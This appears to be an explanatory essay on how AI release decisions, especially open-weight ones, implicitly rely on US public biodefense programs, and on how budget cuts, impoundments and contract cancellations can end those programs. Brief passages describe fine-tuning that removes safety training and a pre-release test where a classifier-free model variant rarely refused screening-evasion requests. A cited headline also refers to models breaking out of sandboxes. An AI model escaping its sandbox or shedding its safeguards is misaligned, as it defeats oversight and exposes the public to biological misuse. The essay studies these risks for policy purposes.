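# Political durability of the public defenses that AI release judgments rely on

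## Release judgments and the public defenses behind them

Political durability is the likelihood that a public defense keeps working through changes of government, budget and policy. A public defense is any protection against misuse that depends on government money, staff or legal authority, such as an outbreak surveillance network or a vaccine development program. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has to estimate how much harm people could do with it, which depends partly on how well society would contain that harm. If health agencies would catch an outbreak early and treat the people exposed, a model with some biological skill looks less dangerous. But Congress funds most of the American agencies involved one year at a time, and starting in 2025 the federal government cut several of them.

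### What a release judgment decides

A release judgment is a decision, with its stated reasons, on whether and how to make an AI model available. It is usually a choice among degrees of access, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. At the first level, the developer keeps the model to itself. At the second, outsiders can use the model through an app. At the third, they can send it requests from their own software, and at the fourth they can also fine-tune it, or train it further for their own purposes. From the fifth level on, the developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned) for anyone to download. The last two levels add the training data and code, one with restrictions on use and the other without.

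The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most here. Through the fourth level, the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers its provider controls. From the fifth level on, the model has open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a provider hosting a model can update safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the model down. A developer that has published the weights can do none of these things.

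Providers used most of these controls in 2026. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations that apply and pass a check (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable blocks a biology request, a different model, Opus 5, answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Safeguards can also change after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut an earlier Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too much harmless work, but kept blocking dual-use virology and toxicology. OpenAI built its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6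 from the same weights as its flagship GPT-6 Astra and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On one set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and Astra refused 29.2% (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo*, 2026). In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

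Much of this protection is outside the model's weights. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before the model's release in November 2026. When SecureBio switched off the classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark about evading screening, although every variant with its full safeguards did refuse, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. If someone had published the early variant's weights, downloaders would have received the model without the classifiers, and it would rarely have refused such requests.

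### Why publication runs one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still get a copy that someone else has stored or posted elsewhere. Fixes are also harder to apply to open models. The company running a hosted model can update it for all users at once, whereas users of downloaded weights may keep the old version.

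Safeguards inside the weights also don't hold up well, because users can fine-tune them away. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful skills. Theft, like publication, makes a closed model more open, probably with fewer precautions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

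Open weights also have lasting benefits, so none of this makes them a mistake. Laboratories without hundreds of millions of dollars can study and adapt them, speakers of neglected languages can get models that work in their language, and hospitals or firms can run them without sending private data to anyone. Irreversibility becomes a problem when the facts behind the release decision later change, such as the strength of a country's defenses.

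The decision also comes up for increasingly capable models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Zhang gives a biological example. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability, so the small gap was not enough by itself to decide whether to release the weights.

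Risk managers usually use several layers of defense, so that a threat that gets past one will meet another. Zhang lists four from the *International AI Safety Report*: changes in training, controls at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist and recover from harm. With open weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, users can remove the deployment controls, and fine-tuning can undo at least some of the training changes. Societal resilience is the only layer that publication doesn't weaken, so a judgment in favor of open weights relies on it more than a judgment in favor of hosting does, whether or not the developer says so.

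### From the model to the casualties

Developers now treat biological misuse as a real possibility. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical, according to a passage from its November 2026 card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

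These ratings describe what models might enable, but the laboratory evidence is more modest. In a 2025 experiment, novices did laboratory work with the help of language models. The models often gave wrong advice, and the novices did not clearly benefit from them, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security News Wire summarizes. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is limited evidence about current ones.

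A small group that wants to cause an epidemic might use a model to fill gaps in its knowledge. It still has to obtain materials, produce a biological agent and release it, and it may fail at any of these steps. If it succeeds, people fall ill and see doctors, who at first mistake the cases for something ordinary. Eventually someone notices a pattern, a laboratory identifies the cause, officials warn the public and isolate cases, and drugs or vaccines reach those at risk. How many people die depends a great deal on how long it takes to get from the first illnesses to this response.

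Governments also act on the first half, where companies do much of the work under government rules. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, identifies two choke points at this stage: safeguards on the models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The U.S. Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture keep a list of 63 regulated agents and toxins, and export controls bring the total to about 150. CSIS worries that screening against lists will miss newly designed sequences. The federal government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

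Once an agent is spreading, public bodies handle most of the response. The table shows how the United States divided that work at the start of 2025, before that year's cuts.

| Job | What it involves | Main US bodies, start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Spotting unusual illness in emergency rooms, laboratory reports, wastewater and air samples | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with state and local health departments; the Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch air samplers |
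| Diagnosis | Identifying the agent and testing patients for it | The Laboratory Response Network of public laboratories, which the CDC leads; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes tests |
| Medical countermeasures | Developing, making and approving vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment | National Institutes of Health for early research; the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) for late-stage development; the FDA for approval |
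| Distribution | Getting supplies from warehouses to patients | The Strategic National Stockpile, under HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR); state and local health departments, partly on CDC preparedness grants |
| Coordination | Deciding who does what, and telling the public | ASPR within HHS; the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy; the FBI for the criminal investigation |

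The jobs come roughly in order, and a failure in an early one makes the later ones less effective. A warehouse full of the right antibiotic helps little while doctors still think they are seeing influenza. Delay at the start also gives the outbreak time to grow. For example, if cases doubled every five days, noticing an outbreak twenty days later would mean facing sixteen times as many cases.

Governments pay for most of these defenses because nobody else has much reason to. Everyone shares the benefits of resilience, so any single firm or city is tempted to spend too little. Bengio and colleagues add that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Companies do contribute some money. In Britain, the government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon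 meets DNA*. The lab will do research, but it does not replace a national disease surveillance system.

### Credit and residual risk

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The credit that a defense gets in a release judgment is the share of expected harm it is assumed to prevent. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with all defenses in place.

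Suppose that releasing a model would cause 100 units of expected harm a year if there were no defenses, and that a public defense prevents 60 of them. The credit is 60% and the residual risk is 40 units a year. In symbols, with H for the harm before defenses and c for the credit,

residual risk = H × (1 − c) = 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40.

A developer who would accept 50 units of harm but not 100 can release the model only with the defense in place. If the defense later disappears, the harm goes back to 100, two and a half times what the developer accepted at release. The developer can then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if it is hosted, but not if its weights are open.

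Adding a second defense that normally stops half of cases would cut the residual from 40 to 20, but only if it works equally well on the cases the first one missed. Biological defenses often don't meet that condition. Treatment depends on diagnosis, and diagnosis depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, so a case that one defense misses is more likely to get past the next. Multiplying the shares that each defense lets through, as though the defenses were independent, then underestimates the residual risk.

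Developers often reason about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other technology. Public defenses affect marginal risk even though they are present with or without the new model, and even when nobody mentions them. For example, if existing tools would cause 200 units of harm a year without defenses and the new model would raise this to 300, the marginal risk is 100. A defense that prevents 60% of the harm in both cases lowers the totals to 80 and 120, and the marginal risk to 40.

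The 60% figure is the weak point of the example, because nobody has measured such a number in a real case. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and they cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Any precise figure for credit is therefore a judgment call, and a developer who uses one should explain where it came from.

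### Defenses that last and defenses that need paying for

Some defenses persist once built. Published knowledge is the clearest case, since a genome sequence or vaccine trial result stays available after the grant that paid for it ends. Installed equipment, such as a sequencing machine in a state laboratory or better ventilation in a hospital, lasts for years. Stockpiles last until their contents expire. If a government buys a drug with a five-year shelf life in equal yearly lots and then stops, it loses about a fifth of the original stock each year and has none left after five years, unless tests show that the old doses are still good.

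Other defenses stop when their funding stops. Surveillance is mostly people collecting samples, running tests and reading the results, and nobody can detect this year's outbreak from last year's data. A development contract pays a company to take a vaccine through its next trial, and when the contract ends the company normally turns to other work. A factory kept ready for an emergency needs trained staff and regular production even in years without one. After a budget cut, the factory would probably lose its ability to make vaccine within weeks, even though the building would remain.

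Most programs mix the two kinds. After a budget cut, a laboratory keeps its sequencer but may lose the technician who runs it and the money for chemicals. A canceled vaccine project leaves behind papers and perhaps frozen samples, but the people who knew how to make the process work move to other jobs.

The mixture matters because the lasting parts tend to depend on the others. In the table, surveillance, diagnosis and coordination consist largely of staff and running costs, and the stockpile, the most durable asset, is used only after those three have worked. A developer could confirm that the vaccine is in the warehouse and will keep for another four years, and still overestimate the protection it provides if the people who would notice the outbreak and hand out the doses are on one-year funding.

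## How release frameworks count public defenses

A release framework (a developer's published rules for assessing and releasing its models) can count public defenses explicitly or implicitly. It counts a defense explicitly when it lists a defense outside the developer's control and lets it change the decision. It counts a defense implicitly when the defense is part of the background, for example in a threat scenario in which a terrorist can't buy a restricted material. Some tests don't count public defenses, because they measure only whether a model could help someone make and use a weapon, not how many people would then die. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework for open-weight models counts defenses explicitly, and Meta's framework counts them mostly implicitly. Neither framework lists the weakening of a public defense among the events that call for a new assessment.

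### The societal adaptation argument

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, made the general case for relying on society's defenses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Their main reason is that training keeps getting cheaper, which makes it harder to keep a given capability out of people's hands. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules for every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually reach small firms and perhaps private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

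"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five steps: the development of a capability, its spread, its dangerous use, an initial harm, and the wider effects of that harm. Developers have most control over the first two steps, and adaptation works on the other three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but the categories also fit a biological attack. Screening DNA orders would be avoidance, filtering air to prevent infection would be defense, and treating patients would be remedy.

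By this argument, if society doesn't adapt, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open-weight models is to restrict openness. With enough adaptation, society could get more of the benefits at less risk. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt. Safe open release therefore requires adaptation that lasts for as long as people can use the model.

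Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to adapt, which means the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. On this definition, a country could lose a vaccine program and still be resilient if it had the people and money to notice the gap and fill it. They also warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even temporarily. In their cycle, society drops an adaptation after measuring how well it works, but there is no step for the times when governments drop programs that work.

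### Explicit credit in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes societal resilience part of the release decision. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It covers open models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier. It accompanies a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, many of whose procedures assume that the developer can still control access, monitor use or roll back a release.

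The framework has four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people run the model, for what, and under what regulation and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and no provider enforces the same limits everywhere |
| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources | Every group gets access at once, and a skilled team can strip the safeguards and share the result |
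| Enabling capability (C) | What the model can do without added safeguards | The relevant level is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience (R) | Society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example through DNA order screening, cybersecurity and public education | Defenders can also run the model and adapt it |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can safely absorb. A release crosses the threshold when its risk exceeds that capacity, so the same model can pass or fail "depending on the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release". This is explicit credit in the full sense, because greater resilience could make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable.

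Tse and colleagues give no formula and recommend a holistic judgment, but an inequality makes the role of time easier to see. Let X be the exposure that E, T and C create together, and R(t) the resilience at time t, with the release at t = 0. The framework's condition is

X ≤ R(0).

After publication, X may rise as people find better ways to fine-tune the model, and R may fall if a government cuts programs. The release stays acceptable only if X ≤ R(t) still holds in later years.

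Assessors also have to decide whose resilience to use. Tse and colleagues write of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download open weights, and an outbreak that starts where health services are weak may spread to places where they are strong. A developer would get very different answers by using the weakest country, an average, or only its home country. Regulation also falls under two terms, because Tse and colleagues put the regulatory environment and oversight under E but include mandatory DNA checks among their examples of resilience. A government that repealed a screening law might therefore raise exposure and lower resilience at once, and a careless assessor could count the same loss twice.

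Tse and colleagues expect resilience to change, but they mostly discuss how it might grow. Open models let defenders build local tools and respond faster, though the effect on overall risk depends on whether defenses improve and spread faster than threats. They suggest that collective safety work might allow developers to raise capability thresholds over time, but they don't discuss what a developer should do if resilience falls.

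The instructions for reassessment have the same gap, since a developer could follow them carefully and not notice that a government had closed a surveillance program. Developers should test again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, model architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release method, and periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release.

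Tse and colleagues examine the durability of the model's own safeguards at length. They tell developers that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training by others, and they are pessimistic that it will. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated advanced methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Tests can also make these safeguards look more durable than they are. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and that developers should report the extra uncertainty. They don't extend this reasoning to public defenses, although it would also apply to a disease surveillance network on one-year funding. In this part of the framework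 they call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after publication, although their threshold also relies on resilience.

An assessment places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models in full if the risk from versions modified by others is also acceptable. Yellow-zone models call for a restricted or gradual release, and red-zone models for suspending the release. Z.AI took the gradual approach with its own GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A gradual release gives a developer more time to see how society copes, but only until the weights are published.

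If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are released, Tse and colleagues say mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". Their post-release measures include identity checks and usage monitoring by hosting platforms, watermarks that help trace copies, and shared systems for early warning and incident response. They acknowledge that people can defeat watermarks with some effort. If the model became unacceptable because public defenses weakened, the response would have to make up for that loss while relying partly on the same weakened agencies.

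### Implicit credit in Meta's framework

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, covers hosted and open models. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as low-skilled groups obtaining known biological weapons, and writes scenarios in which a model contributes to them. If releasing a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta rates the model High and releases it only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

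Much depends on what counts as a mitigation. For chemical and biological risks, Meta lists refusals trained into the model and separate systems that block dangerous answers, but not vaccine programs, surveillance networks or other public defenses. Its example of an acceptable result includes safe responses to at least 80% of requests on BioTIER, a test of biological misuse, and to at least 40% under adversarial attack. Meta assesses residual risk using model evaluations, reported incidents involving other models, and tests of its own mitigations. These passages don't show Meta relying on public biodefense to justify a release.

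Public defenses matter earlier, when Meta decides which outcomes the framework should cover. Each outcome has to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". An outcome is irremediable if its effects become inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them, and whether such a measure exists depends partly on public agencies. If existing drugs could reliably contain an outbreak, for example, Meta might leave that outcome to its other safety processes. Meta has included three chemical and biological outcomes, so it apparently doesn't expect public defenses to remedy them, and it probably gives those defenses little credit at this stage.

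Meta's "net new" criterion could exclude an outcome because public defenses have weakened. An outcome is net new if it could not currently be achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost without general-purpose AI. Whether it could be depends partly on existing defenses. Suppose a crude attack would fail to cause mass casualties today because hospitals would detect it early. If surveillance deteriorated, the same attack might succeed without AI. The outcome would then no longer be net new, and Meta could remove it from the framework just as the danger increased. The wording allows this, although a sensible reviewer would probably refuse to apply the criterion that way.

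Meta may also consider how hard it is to get restricted materials or laboratory facilities. Governments maintain some of these obstacles through licensing and export controls, so Meta would be implicitly counting a public defense. This applies only to making a weapon, and Meta's framework has no equivalent for responding to an outbreak.

Defenses are easier to see in Meta's cybersecurity tests than in the biology tests. In one scenario, the target has security practices typical of its kind, and testers run the model against simulated networks with standard defenses. As an example of High risk, Meta describes a model that completes at least one of the hardest network challenges without triggering an alert. If typical defenses changed, Meta could update the simulated network and rerun the test. The biology tests measure what the model can do, sometimes in comparison with human experts, but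 don't simulate a health department trying to contain an outbreak.

In a broad reassessment clause, Meta promises to update a model's published risk report promptly after a change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier assessment, giving a major incident and a move from hosted to open release as examples. The end of a vaccine program could qualify, though Meta doesn't mention this case. Someone at the company would first have to realize that the earlier assessment relied on the program, which is difficult if that reliance was only implicit.

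### OpenAI, Anthropic and the European code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves room to credit public defenses implicitly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI considers a danger relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A harm that health agencies could reverse might fail the last condition. But this is only a possible reading, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI counts on any particular agency.

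Persuasion is a clearer case of leaving a risk to society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, objects to OpenAI treating persuasion as a matter for a "society-level response". It accepts that society should handle many aspects of the problem, but argues that society couldn't cope with the level of persuasion that OpenAI's first framework classed as Critical, even if it prepared in advance. In a release decision, leaving a risk to society is close to assuming that society will fully deal with it. Before doing so, a developer would need good evidence that someone was doing that work.

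According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has therefore accepted that a release rule can depend on what others do, though the reported clause concerns competitors and not governments.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after GPT-6 Astra came close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach in terms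 of measures it can operate itself: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

OpenAI also wants stronger public defenses. Its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), proposes using AI to identify biological threats earlier and develop new countermeasures. But the plan is a policy proposal and isn't evidence that OpenAI relies on government programs when it approves models.

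Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, at least as it stood in 2025, does not take public health defenses into account. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) quotes the company's policy, under which a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test does not include the size of the resulting outbreak, which depends on the public response. Anthropic's 2026 judgment on Fable 5.1 also concerned the help that a model could give in making a weapon. Because this kind of threshold does not rely on public defenses, it is not undermined when a government changes course and cuts a surveillance program.

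The European code places its duties mainly on model providers. For open models with systemic risk, Tse and colleagues list evaluations, adversarial testing, tracking and reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. Incident reports could show that a public defense had failed, but only after someone had been harmed. None of these duties would alert a provider when a government closes a program.

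### Open release under present biodefense

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation. His baseline was a world where only well-protected closed models have such abilities. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a very lethal pandemic. He used COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as the model for such a pandemic, and thought that open weights would raise its probability by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

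Greenblatt's numbers are rough, as he says. An added 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require an added chance of about 0.33%, which is higher than "somewhat more than 0.1%" suggests. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be as large.

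This estimate depends heavily on biodefense. Greenblatt wrote that much better DNA synthesis screening and other measures could reduce the risk, and that at some far higher level of biodefense technology it would disappear. He expected many deaths because those measures were not in place, so he gave no credit for defenses that governments might build later. But the comparison with COVID-19 implicitly includes some credit for public defenses, because its death toll reflects the hospitals, testing and vaccines that countries had or developed at the time. An equally dangerous virus would probably kill more people if these defenses were weaker. The estimate could therefore be too low for a period after large cuts to them, even if the chance of an attack stayed the same.

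Greenblatt thought such releases would do more harm than good if judged only on biological risk and ordinary benefits, but he did not conclude that people should campaign against them. He thought open weights would also help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of AI's capabilities, which would probably reduce the risk of AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and his conclusion depends heavily on figures like this one. Someone who accepts his biological estimate but thinks takeover much less likely would have a strong reason to oppose open release until biodefense improves. He said companies publishing such models should at least filter virology out of the training data and publicly support better DNA screening.

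In cybersecurity, some writers are more willing to let society respond as problems appear. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* disputes the argument that digital infrastructure won't be ready for an open model as capable as Claude Mythos. It points to alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 that later subsided, and warns that broad restrictions on open models could weaken cybersecurity. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* proposes a more general test, under which preemptive action is worth its political downsides only if waiting for a first, smaller incident would be too late. The essay concludes that AI takeover meets this test but criminals hacking people with open models does not.

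Waiting for a first incident means relying on a response that hasn't happened yet. That may be reasonable for much of cybersecurity, where software companies can often patch a flaw quickly, but responding to biological attacks is harder. RAND (2026) lists nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including early warning, attribution of attacks and rapid outbreak response. It cautions that some will take years to build, test and put into use, and that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap in protection. RAND also finds that several of the measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A developer who publishes weights expecting society to respond to the first attack is therefore assuming that the agencies involved, in more than one country, will still have their staff and funding when the attack comes.

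## How a government ends a defense program

A public defense in the United States needs legal authority, money, staff and usually outside contractors or grantees. Losing any one of these can stop the work, so a program can end without anyone deciding to abolish it. Congress writes the laws and the budget, the White House controls how quickly money reaches agencies, and agency officials sign and cancel contracts.

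### How money reaches a program

Congress normally passes two kinds of law for a program. An authorization sets up the program and describes what the agency may do, but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, usually for one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). If Congress hasn't finished the year's appropriations by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually keeps spending near the previous year's level. If it passes neither, much of the government shuts down.

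An appropriation only gives an agency permission to spend. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first apportions the money, releasing it in portions so that the agency doesn't run out early. The agency then obligates it by making a binding commitment, such as signing a contract, and the Treasury pays the bills as they arrive. *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes impoundment as withholding money before the agency can commit it.

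Most appropriations also have a deadline for new commitments. An agency has to commit one-year money by the end of the fiscal year, and two-year money by the end of the following one. No-year money stays available until the agency has used it. After a deadline passes, the agency can generally keep paying for existing commitments for another five years. For example, if it signs a vaccine contract in September, the last month of the fiscal year, it can still make payments on that contract in October.

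A program can have more than one kind of funding. ASPR, the health agency that includes BARDA, received $308 million for pandemic influenza in fiscal 2026. About $280 million of it was no-year money and $28 million was annual, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

### Lower appropriations and expired authorizations

Cutting a program's appropriation is the slowest and most public way to end it. The President proposes a budget, both chambers of Congress pass a bill, and the President signs it. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $3.3 billion for ASPR, $355 million less than in 2026. The request included nothing for the Hospital Preparedness Program, which had received $240 million for its agreements with states and other partners. A request has no legal force, and in late November 2026 the government was operating under a continuing resolution set to expire on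 December 11. States and hospitals have months to object to a proposed cut, but once Congress has enacted it, a court can't order Congress to provide the money, so states and hospitals have to wait for another appropriation.

Congress can also shrink a program by keeping its budget level while prices rise. ASPR reports that the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, had level funding for a decade. With inflation of 3% a year, a level budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

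A program can often continue after its authorization expires, because Congress can keep appropriating money for it and the agency can usually keep operating it. Key parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main authorization for federal biodefense, expired in September 2023, but Congress still gave BARDA about $1 billion for fiscal 2025. An expiry does more damage if the law gave someone a power or a legal protection that money can't replace. That protection ends on the date written in the law, without further notice, and a court can't extend it.

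### Withheld and rescinded money

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, defines an impoundment as any action or inaction by which the executive branch delays or withholds enacted funding. Presidents impounded funds for a long time with little dispute. Thomas Jefferson, for example, left $50,000 for gunboats unspent in 1803 because tensions on the Mississippi had eased. Richard Nixon went further and claimed he could withhold money from programs he opposed, so Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974.

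GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes the two ways the act lets the President withhold money, both of which require notifying Congress. A deferral delays spending temporarily, for example to save money through greater efficiency, and can't continue past the end of the fiscal year. A rescission cancels the money permanently. The President can propose one for policy reasons and withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session while Congress considers it. If Congress doesn't pass a bill canceling the money in that time, the agency has to make it available. Congress passed such a bill in July 2025, the first since 1992.

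Agencies can also delay spending for ordinary administrative reasons. GAO's *Department of the Interior—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* found a 30-day pause in a water recycling program lawful, partly because it was short and Interior still planned to use all the money on time. But GAO's *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance* concluded that OMB broke the law in 2019 when it withheld about $214 million in security assistance for policy reasons, by adding footnotes to nine apportionment schedules.

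If the President proposes a rescission in late September, one-year money will expire before the 45-day hold ends, so the delay becomes a cancellation. This is called a pocket rescission. Normally the money survives if Congress does nothing, but the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that near the end of the fiscal year, inaction lets the cancellation succeed.

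President Trump used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, the first in nearly 50 years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. He used another on $810 million of mostly domestic spending on September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the elections. Most of the 2026 money was for health department programs serving refugees and unaccompanied minors, so the cut wasn't aimed at biodefense, but annual biodefense money also expires at the end of the fiscal year.

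GAO and OMB disagree about whether pocket rescissions are legal, and *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, sets out both readings. GAO relies on the act's requirement that money "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it. An agency can't commit expired money, so withholding money until it expires violates that requirement. OMB replies that the act expressly stops deferrals from continuing into the next fiscal year but has no such rule for rescissions. GAO's reading fits the act's purpose better, because OMB's would let a President cancel almost any expiring money by waiting until the second half of August to propose rescinding it.

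It is less clear who can enforce GAO's reading. In August 2025, a federal appeals court held that nonprofit groups couldn't enforce the Impoundment Control Act through the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies, because Congress had given that job to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The Supreme Court then let the foreign aid cancellation go ahead. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court found that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred the lawsuit and cited possible harm to the conduct of foreign affairs, but said this was not a final ruling on the merits.

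GAO's opinion *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (September 2026) repeats that the President can't withhold money past its expiry. The opinion will probably have little practical effect unless GAO sues. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sued over an impoundment in 1975, but both sides asked the court to dismiss the case after the agency started using the money again.

Six states and several groups that receive federal money sued over the 2026 cancellation. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that one judge temporarily stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring. Because the 2026 cuts are mostly domestic, these cases are a better guide to what could happen to US biodefense than the foreign aid case. Congress could also settle the matter by passing a House bill that would make OMB release money at least 90 days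 before it expires.

### Canceled contracts and revoked grants

Even if the money reaches an agency, officials can end the project it was meant to fund. Federal contracts typically include a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end all or part of a contract when that is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. A contracting officer sends a written notice, which can take effect the same day. The officer can also reduce the scope, for example by paying a company to finish a trial but not to prepare for manufacturing. In 2025, the health department ended or reduced a group of mRNA vaccine projects through such decisions.

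If an agency cancels a contract, the company can recover its costs, the expense of closing down and a reasonable profit on finished work, but generally not the profit it expected on the rest. If it objects, it can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Either can award money but rarely restores a canceled project. The agency may not need to cancel, because many contracts have a short base period followed by options to extend, and they end if the agency doesn't use the next option.

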